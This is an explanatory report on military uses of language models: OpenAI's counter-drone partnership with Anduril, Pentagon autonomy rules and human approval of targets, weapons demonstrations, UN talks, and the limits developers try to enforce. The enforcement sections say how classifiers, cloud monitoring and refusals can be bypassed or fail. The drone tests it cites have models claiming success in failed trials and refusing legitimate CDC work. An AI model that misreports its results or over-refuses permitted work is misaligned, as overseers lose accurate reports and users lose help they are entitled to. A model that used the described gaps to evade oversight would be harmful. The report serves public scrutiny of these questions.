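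OpenAI, which had dropped its blanket ban on military use that January, presented the work as defensive. Engadget reports that a spokesperson told the Washington Post the deal complied with company rules because it focused on systems that defend against pilotless aerial threats, and that the company said the partnership did not cover other uses. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described counter-drone work as the "initial focus" of a partnership for national security missions. This wording leaves more room for expansion than OpenAI's statement does.

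Some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum within hours. Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* quotes the Washington Post's report on the messages. Employees asked how OpenAI could keep Anduril from turning systems aided by OpenAI's technology against aircraft with human pilots, or stop the military from using them in other ways. One thought the company was playing down what it means to do business with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about its reputation. Another commenter argued that defensive uses still militarise AI, noting that Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was also designed to defend against air attack.

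Executives answered that the work was limited to defensive systems intended to save American lives. They also argued that democratic governments should have the best technology, since authoritarian ones would use AI for military purposes anyway. Some employees replied that the United States had sold weapons to authoritarian allies, while others supported the deal. OpenAI said its policy team had vetted the project. Employees had asked how OpenAI would detect or prevent other uses of the technology, but the reported replies do not include an answer.

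### What has become public since

Nearly two years later, there is no public record of a fielded product from the partnership, or of a test or Lattice feature that uses an OpenAI model. When The Decoder summarised OpenAI's defence work in February 2026, it reported nothing about the Anduril partnership beyond the original announcement and the dispute among staff.

Military work often stays secret, so the partnership could have produced a classified prototype or quietly ended without producing anything. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft's cloud service while OpenAI's rules still banned military use. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that layers of opacity make it very hard to understand the effects of military AI.

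OpenAI has since made a separate agreement with the Pentagon. According to Goldman's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), Sam Altman announced it on 27 February 2026, a few hours after telling employees that a deal was emerging. This agreement also met resistance among staff. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over how the company had handled it.

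In its explanation of its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI describes the deployment as "cloud-only (not at the edge)", where the edge means computers in vehicles or close to sensors. A cloud model could still serve a counter-drone post with a dependable connection, although jamming might cut that connection. The agreement is OpenAI's own, so its terms may not apply to products that Anduril sells.

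Contractors can also use OpenAI's technology at the edge by running its open-weight models offline. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) describes significant interest in this from the US military and defence contractors, though that interest is not evidence of a counter-drone product.

### Lattice's counter-drone contracts

The partnership produced no public results, but Lattice became central to American counter-drone defence. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) announced on 15 October 2025 that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, which means calculating how and when an effector should act on a track. An Army officer said the competition had taken place in a realistic operational environment, but the announcement gives no scores.

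On 10 November Anduril announced that the Army had also selected it for the IBCS Maneuver programme, with Lattice as the fire-control platform for counter-drone missions. The release, carried by ASDNews as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), describes software that lets one operator manage several threats at once. Anduril says that in a seven-day trial in Arizona, Lattice connected within hours to a sensor and an effector it had not worked with before, and live-fire intercepts destroyed all four targets. With so few shots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate extends down to about 51 per cent. The release gives no speeds or ranges for the targets, and Munoz reports that Anduril did not disclose the contract's cost or duration.

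In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work across the US government, adopted Lattice as its common command software. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026) describes a $20 billion purchasing arrangement that replaces dozens of separate contracts. The $20 billion is the arrangement's total value, not the amount the government has spent. The first order was worth $87 million, less than half of one per cent of that total, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement*.

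By September 2026 Lattice was the core system in Northern Command's Falcon Peak exercise. Vincent reports that at least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their sensor and targeting data into it. The organisers wanted equipment from different manufacturers to work together as soon as it was plugged in. Sharing data through one system would also make it easier to give a language model a broad picture of the airspace, since one connection could reach data from many sensors.

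None of these accounts links a language model to the fire-control award or to IBCS Maneuver. Ames, Anduril's November release and Munoz do not mention OpenAI, and neither Scher nor Vincent mentions a language model in connection with the later work. Automated fire control does not need one, because conventional software can predict a drone's path and assign an interceptor. A language model could connect to Lattice through its developer interface, but this does not show that the Army has connected one.

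The OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) classifies the selection as an AI hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but none has been reported. The classification is based on the general risks of autonomous weapons and contains no claim about language models.

### Hard cases for "defensive"

OpenAI limits the partnership to pilotless threats, but the partnership's announcement makes that limit difficult to apply. Anduril lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with people aboard, among the dangers to American and allied forces. The stated focus was still on drones, so this does not prove that the companies intended to use the models against pilots. But the fused sensor picture contains every aircraft the sensors detect, and a slow light aeroplane can resemble a large drone on radar. To keep strictly to the limit,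 the system would have to withhold the model's help whenever an aircraft might have a person aboard, which is when an operator most needs help identifying it.

Lattice can also assign tasks to attack drones. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that Anduril is developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. A model that ranks approaching aircraft by danger could rank vehicles on a road by military value if someone changed the prompt. A harness might also give the model a function for sending an attack drone to a track instead of one for launching interceptors.

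Even a system that only shoots down drones can support an attack. In Anduril's November release, the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, says the technology must serve a platoon leader on the move as well as a fixed base. If the platoon is advancing on a village, shooting down the defenders' drones protects the soldiers and helps them take it.

Defence against drones can also mean attacking people. Radio sensors may locate a drone's pilot, and killing the pilot could be the surest way to prevent the next attack. A model used for defence could therefore recommend targeting a person.

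Bystanders are at risk as well. A drone that loses power keeps moving forward while it falls. Ignoring air resistance, it travels:

distance = speed × √(2 × height ÷ 9.8)

Wreckage from a drone flying at 30 metres a second and a height of 100 metres would travel about 136 metres forward as it fell. In the earlier example, the wreckage of a drone stopped 500 metres out would land roughly 364 metres from the base, perhaps on a road or a house. An interceptor that missed would also come down, possibly with its explosive still aboard. The crew may be right to accept that risk, but self-defence alone is not enough to justify endangering bystanders.

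### The case for the distinction

Defence and attack still differ despite these examples. A drone approaching a barracks usually has nobody aboard, so shooting it down destroys a machine and may save the people in the barracks, while an accurate strike on a barracks kills the people inside. If a model mistakes a harmless drone for a hostile one, the usual result is a destroyed drone, but a similar mistake about a building or a car can kill a family.

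Refusing to help with counter-drone defence also has consequences, because the threat is real. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, reports in *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026) that, according to the head of US Central Command, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the early days of its war with the United States. It also reports that a drone attack in Kuwait killed six American troops on 1 March 2026. If a language model gave an overloaded crew a few more seconds to recognise such a drone, it could save lives without choosing anyone to kill.

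Time pressure also strengthens the case for help from a model in defence. A force planning an attack can often delay it while a person checks the target again, but a crew under drone attack cannot. The crew also has less time to notice the model's mistakes, so the case is stronger for having the model rank threats than for letting it fire.

A customer can limit the system to defence by giving it a closed list of functions that act only on airborne tracks within a few kilometres of a base. A separate check could block shots over houses. These restrictions would rule out most attacks on people and buildings, but they would not resolve the case of the light aeroplane.

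The term "defensive" is therefore much more useful for describing a particular installation, with its weapons and permissions, than for describing a language model or Lattice, since the same software can be used for defence or attack. The plan to train models on Anduril's data makes this distinction more important, because a model trained to assess aircraft would keep that ability in an installation with other weapons.

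OpenAI's promise also covered only its work with Anduril. OpenAI's open-weight model later appeared in bids for the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, which extends well beyond counter-drone defence, and one unnamed person told the Los Angeles Times that the company might help install it. This did not break the promise, but employees who had hoped OpenAI's military drone work would stay defensive could no longer count on that.

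## Weapon release and human judgement

Even a system that only defends a base needs someone to decide when it fires. Officials and companies often say there will be "a human in the loop", but this could mean that a person chooses the target, gives permission to attack it, presses the button, or only watches.

### Selection, authority and release

Target selection is the choice of a particular object or group of objects to attack. Engagement authority is permission to use force against that target. A person holds this permission directly or receives it under standing rules. Weapon release is the final act that sends a weapon or its effect at the target.

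Different people can choose the target, authorise fire and press the button. At an air-defence post, a captain might choose track 214 as a target under a colonel's standing order that allows the captain to fire at hostile drones within 5 kilometres. A sergeant then presses the button. If a language model put track 214 on a list of targets and the captain accepted the list unread, the sergeant would still press the same button, so the fact that a human pressed it is not evidence that a human chose the target.

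Armed forces can arrange human control in three main ways, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Common name | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each engagement | Human in the loop | The weapon does not fire |
| A person can stop an engagement | Human on the loop | The weapon fires |
| A person sets limits beforehand | Human out of the loop | The weapon fires at whatever fits the limits |

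Suppose software announces six attacks at once, ten seconds before release, and an operator needs four seconds to judge each one. The operator has time to judge two. The other four go ahead unexamined if attacks proceed unless the operator stops them, but don't happen if each attack needs approval. Requiring approval is safer when the targets are cars on a road, but it could be disastrous when they are drones about to hit a barracks.

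With limits set beforehand, the risk depends on how long the system runs and what passes through its area:

expected wrong attacks = harmless objects that enter the area × chance of mistaking one for a target

If 200 harmless vehicles cross the area each hour and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets, it will attack two an hour on average, or twelve in six hours. A commander can reduce that number by choosing a smaller area or a shorter period, but needs to know roughly how much civilian traffic to expect.

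The same weapon may also operate under more than one arrangement for human control. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Someone who watches an operator approve a shot cannot tell whether the weapon would have fired without that approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

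The main American policy on these arrangements is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest public edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

That edition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the military to adopt AI faster and, as DefenseScoop (2026) reports, requires an update of the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in force.

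The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it does not mean that a person must approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that the 2012 edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 revision added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

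Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic object that neither edition explains what "appropriate" means. Leaving the term undefined gives commanders flexibility, since approving each shot may suit a planned strike but not a defence against dozens of incoming missiles. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because a commander can argue that very little judgement was appropriate in the circumstances.

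The Department of Defense's summary lists other, more concrete requirements. A weapon must have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The full text also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

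The directive binds the Department of Defense, including the armed services and the combatant commands, but not the CIA, allied armies or private citizens. It affects companies mainly when they want to sell the department a weapon. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

#### Which weapons need senior review

The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. The current definition is almost the same, and it still covers a weapon that an operator can override, provided the weapon could otherwise select and engage targets by itself.

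A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces in full, allows software in such a weapon to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. The operator must keep control over the choice of target. Because the directive defines an operator as a person, a language model's choice cannot count as an operator's selection.

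Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The Harvard clinic notes that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

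Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. DefenseScoop (2023) lists several further exemptions, mostly for defence:

- weapons under an operator's supervision that protect bases from time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks that leave little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers
- the defence of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard
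- weapons under an operator's supervision that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles
- non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Much counter-drone work could fit the first of these exemptions. A post where software chooses which incoming drones to shoot down while an operator watches might never need senior review, even if a language model ranked the threats. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but this wording leaves unclear whether it covers a light aeroplane with a person inside. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the one on human judgement.

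#### Where a language model fits

The directive, which took effect eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, has no rules specific to language models. It covers AI in general, requiring weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

A model that drafts plans on a headquarters computer may fall outside the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, because the computer is not a weapon. The 2012 edition excluded unarmed, uncrewed platforms, and the 2023 edition has a similar exclusion. An orchestrator for unarmed scout boats could therefore enter service without a weapons review. If the Navy later armed one of the boats, reviewers would have to decide whether the orchestrator had become part of a weapon system. A thorough review of the boat could still miss the software that generated its target list.

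Some evidence suggests that the department follows its broader AI principles unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, so the problem may well extend beyond the projects surveyed.

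Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update of the directive could endanger American troops and their allies. He worried about shorter testing and less room for operators' judgement. He asked six questions, according to his office, including how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American forces by mistake.

### Who selected the target?

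Suppose an officer tells an orchestrator to protect a convoy, an order that leaves most of the important choices open. A language model writes a plan, and the officer clicks "approve". Whether the officer or the model selected the target depends largely on what the plan contained.

| What the officer approves | Who selected the target |
|---|---|
| "Drone 3 attacks track 31", with a picture of the boat and the reasons for suspecting it | The officer, on the model's advice |
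| A plan of sixty lines, three of which name boats to attack | The officer on paper, but the model in practice if the officer did not study those lines |
| "Attack any boat that comes within 1 kilometre at more than 30 kilometres an hour" | The officer chose the rule, and software will select the boats |
| "Neutralise threats to the convoy" | Software, since the officer approved only an aim |

Under the directive's definitions, the first plan could belong to a semi-autonomous weapon. The last two describe an autonomous weapon if the drones attack without further approval. The second is the hardest to classify because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have selected the targets but does not specify how closely the operator must have examined them.

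The argument that human approval is enough is based on how armed forces already work. Commanders rarely write their own plans. Staff officers propose targets, routes and timings, and the commander accepts or rejects the plan. The commander is responsible for an accepted plan even without having chosen every detail. According to this argument, the same arrangement should be acceptable when a model drafts the plan, provided the draft is as good as a staff officer's.

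An officer who approves an attack should not escape blame by pointing to the software. But an officer can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target, because a model may have picked it. Approval makes the choice the officer's own only if the officer knows what the target is, has grounds for judging it and can refuse.

#### Time and trust

An officer with ten minutes to review forty targets has 15 seconds for each. In a planned strike, the officer can ask for more time or approve ten targets and postpone the rest. In air defence, where the decision may take seconds, the operator can end up approving each target by reflex. Setting limits beforehand may then preserve more human judgement than requiring the operator to approve every target.

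Approval can still be useful if the officer misses some errors. The number of wrong targets that remain after a review is:

wrong targets attacked = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of errors the officer misses

If two of forty proposed targets (5 per cent) are wrong and the reviewing officer misses half of the errors, one wrong target remains.

The officer may check proposals less carefully as they get better. Suppose a human staff proposes forty targets and gets 10 per cent wrong, and the officer, who knows their habits, misses 40 per cent of the errors. That leaves 1.6 wrong targets. A model that gets only 5 per cent wrong leaves 1.8 if the officer trusts it and misses 90 per cent of its errors. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more accurate model can lead to more wrong attacks.

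Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers identify enemies and civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers weren't trained officers and no lives were at stake, so the rate of reversal may not carry over to a real command post.

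Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This suggests training can help, though a short course might leave officers at the stage where they trust the system too much.

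Neither experiment tested a long plan written by a language model. A fluent summary could make over-reliance worse because a wrong plan may read as smoothly as a correct one. In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests, models reported success in about half of the failed trials. To have a fair chance of catching such an error, an officer needs evidence from outside the model's text, such as the camera picture and the sensor's confidence score.

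An armed force could measure how well approval works by slipping deliberately wrong targets into training plans and counting how many each officer rejects. An officer who approves nearly all of them is not exercising judgement over the targets, even if the procedure requires it.

#### Details the officer did not see

A plan also contains choices that no summary can fully show. The model might have decided which boat a drone should attack if the first one turns away, or what the drone should do if it loses its link. An officer who approves "block the speedboat" may have approved those choices without knowing it.

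Commanders do not see every detail of a human staff's plan either, but a person made each choice. That person can explain it, has a duty to refuse an unlawful order and can face punishment. A model can give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what led to the plan.

Requiring the officer to approve every detail would be impractical. A better rule would let software decide details of movement, such as the route, but require the officer to approve the identity of each target, the evidence for it, the weapon, the area, the time limit and the expected danger to bystanders. If any of these changed, the approval would lapse and the system would need a new one. This would extend the directive's existing requirement about time and area to the target itself.

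The drawback is that a drone out of radio contact would have to let go any target that did not match the approved description. An armed force that accepts this drawback can fairly say that officers select its targets. If it lets the drone find a replacement target, the drone is working as an autonomous weapon from that moment, even though an officer approved the mission.

### A voice-controlled rifle and an armed drone

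Two demonstrations show how these definitions apply when a language model is connected to a weapon.

In January 2025, news outlets reported on videos by a hobbyist engineer, known online as STS 3D, who had connected a rifle on a motorised mount to OpenAI's voice service. In the best-known clip, he tells the system that he is under attack from the front left and front right, and to respond accordingly. The rifle turns and fires in those directions, apparently with blanks. OpenAI cut off his access.

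The engineer chose the directions, and there was no visible target, but "respond accordingly" left the number and spread of the shots to the system. The machine fired on his spoken command, and the clip shows no second confirmation. He was standing next to it and could presumably have shut it down, though the video does not show how quickly. OpenAI's response supports his claim that he used its models. Nobody published an independent test of how accurately the system followed orders, or how often it failed before he got a good recording. Directive 3000.09 did not apply because he was a private citizen.

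Scout AI, which sells an orchestrator for mixed groups of vehicles, gave the second demonstration at a military base in California. WIRED reported it in February 2026 in *This Defense Company Made AI Agents That Blow Things Up*. A person ordered the system to destroy a blue truck and gave its rough location. A large language model turned the order into instructions for smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones. The drones flew to the area, and after one spotted the truck, its onboard model issued the command to fly at the truck and detonate the drone's explosive.

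A person therefore selected the target by description, and software determined which object matched it. The difference hardly matters with one blue truck in an empty training area, but if there had been two blue trucks, the software on the drone would have selected between them. The model on the drone also issued the final order to attack, under authority the person had given at the start.

The published account does not make clear whether someone could have called off the drone in its last seconds, so we can't tell whether a human was on the loop or had only set limits beforehand. A reporter's account of one successful strike is better evidence than a company's claim that its system works, but it provides no failure rate. It also doesn't show what the drones would have done with a similar truck nearby, which would be the most useful thing to test.

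### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member countries began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and reached a deal early on 21 November.

Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. A treaty remains possible, because the eventual rules could be binding or optional and the experts may recommend which, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

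The wording is weak because the convention works by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so the talks went ahead informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Austria and other supporters of firm rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

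Support for negotiations is much wider outside the Geneva talks. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. For the first time, the members have committed to work on a text, but any of them can still block the result in 2028.

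The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A language model can respond differently to the same order, which might make a weapon that relies on it unpredictable. Fixed checks after the model limit where a drone flies but not which object it attacks, so they don't keep the whole system within known bounds.

A treaty's definitions will matter as much as its legal force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". An officer's click on a model's target list is human input, so a treaty with that definition could leave the list unregulated unless it also set out what an officer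 must see and understand before approving an attack.

### Legislation in the United States

Congress has so far legislated mainly on reporting. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law requires a person to approve an attack.

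Lawmakers have begun to consider stronger rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. To become law, the provisions must pass both chambers and either be signed by the president or survive his veto.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to test equipment. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that only the Senate's version contained this provision. The Pentagon is preparing a similar command and aims to have it under way by October 2027. A command with testing authority could measure how often officers catch a model's mistakes, but creating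 one would not by itself determine who has to approve a target.

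## Who enforces the limits on use

OpenAI could stop the hobbyist with the voice-controlled rifle because his commands ran through its servers and his videos were public. A military customer on a secret network is harder to stop because the developer may not see the prompts, the customer can switch to a rival, and the US government has shown that it will punish a supplier whose limits it dislikes.

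A model's use in a weapon system can still be blocked by the developer's usage policy, its contract with the customer, the model's refusals, control of the servers, the company that integrates the system, or the armed force's internal review. Each works only if someone can see the forbidden use and is willing to stop it.

### Usage policies

A usage policy is the developer's written rules for using its model. The developer can change the policy at any time and enforces it mainly by closing accounts, which it can do only after it finds a violation.

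In January 2024 OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" use from its policy. The new policy still barred users from harming others, for example by developing or using weapons. An army that used OpenAI's models to help manage its supply lines would have broken the old rule but not the new one. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* notes that Google reversed a similar ban the following year.

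The rules for military customers can differ from the public ones. In its work with the Pentagon, OpenAI now rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Semi-autonomous weapons are not on this list, so using a model to recommend targets to an operator might not break any of these rules.

Anthropic also had a separate policy for the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit between the two, describes a version that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But the court found that these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon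 used its model.

According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the war with Iran whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know. A developer that does not know whether its tools were used in a strike cannot tell whether the strike broke its policy.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

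A contract gives a developer's rules legal force. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Altman presented human responsibility for the use of force as one of the agreement's principles.

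OpenAI's stated red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the quoted clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. If it allowed a weapon to choose its own targets, the published clause might not stop an OpenAI model from directing that weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, so its unpublished parts may prohibit this.

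OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the directive with its 2023 date, but the sentence about human control gives no date. The difference could soon matter because President Trump has ordered an update of the directive.

OpenAI relies on what it calls a safety stack to detect violations. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that sort prompts or outputs into allowed and suspicious ones. OpenAI says it runs and updates this software itself and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

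The Intercept's documents confirm some of this. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers who can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. But the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers may inspect prompts or only help people use the system. Altman has reportedly told staff that they do not make operational decisions, which suggests that the engineers' presence gives OpenAI no veto over individual strikes. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that neither side would release the contract, the one document that could prove OpenAI's claims.

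OpenAI argues that several layers of protection are better than a usage policy alone. If three independent layers each missed 20 per cent of forbidden uses, the share that got past all three would be:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

But these layers are not fully independent, because they share a definition of what is forbidden. If the contract allows a use, a classifier built to enforce the contract should let it through, and an engineer would have no grounds to object.

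### Can a cloud model direct a weapon?

OpenAI's agreement covers only models in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model at the edge, meaning on the weapon or close to it. This argument is reasonable, because a weapon that must work alone cannot depend on a radio link that an enemy may jam, and a distant model may respond too slowly to steer it in the last seconds.

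But a model can direct a weapon without being on board. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, models in distant data centres flew drones. They were too slow to follow a swerving car, but fast enough to order a drone to attack track 214 and leave the steering to its onboard software. A cloud model could also write the target list before launch, and the drone would then need no link. In Scout AI's demonstration, a large model instructed smaller ones on the vehicles, and a large model in the cloud could do the same.

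Cloud hosting means the model does not run on the weapon, but it can still be used to help choose targets. The contract would have to prevent that. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that critics question whether the contract's limits hold under existing laws and policies.

The main benefit of cloud hosting is that someone, though not necessarily the developer, can monitor and cut off use of the model. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, ran on other companies' cloud services. The court found that Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything.

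thezvi (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, gives a different account, in which Anthropic's classifiers could refuse requests and its engineers could monitor queries. The court's version deserves more weight because it relies on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. OpenAI claims much more control than the court found Anthropic had. If its description is accurate, it could enforce its limits better, but nobody outside the arrangement has confirmed this.

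### Refusals and the disputed clause

A language model can refuse a request even when no person is monitoring its use. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. This protection depends on the information in the prompt. The order "send drone 3 to track 214" does not specify whether drone 3 carries a camera or a bomb. Refusals are also inconsistent. When Ramos Silva and Burke told models to fly a drone far outside its permitted area, the models declined in fewer than half of the trials.

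Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Armies also have reason to want fewer refusals, because their analysts must be able to ask how an enemy missile works.

Pentagon documents suggest that the department tried to put this into a contract. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the department's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The original contracts, from July 2025, were worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", and to refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

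An expanded version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, says the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also describe a model that answers an analyst's questions about weapons but still refuses other requests.

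An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document was an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected this wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence casts doubt on the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. A paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. The government's lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one.

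A draft and a final contract could share the same number, so the signed paper could be consistent with OpenAI's account. The Intercept is not a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the government. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but they do not show whether it was ever in force. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

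### Google and Anthropic in the drone contest

A company can also enforce its limits by declining the work. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), though this does not prove that ethics was the reason.

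Withdrawing early has an advantage over monitoring a product after a sale because reviewers can judge the project from the contest's description and the company's own proposal, without access to military prompts. But the contest continued with other entrants after Google withdrew, and Google later agreed to put its models on classified networks.

Anthropic entered the same contest during tense negotiations with the Pentagon over the company's red lines, according to Bloomberg. The entry did not necessarily contradict those red lines, because Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare and an orchestrator can leave every choice of target to a person. Anthropic's proposal is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included such a limit for the contest's later stages, which involve targets.

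### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

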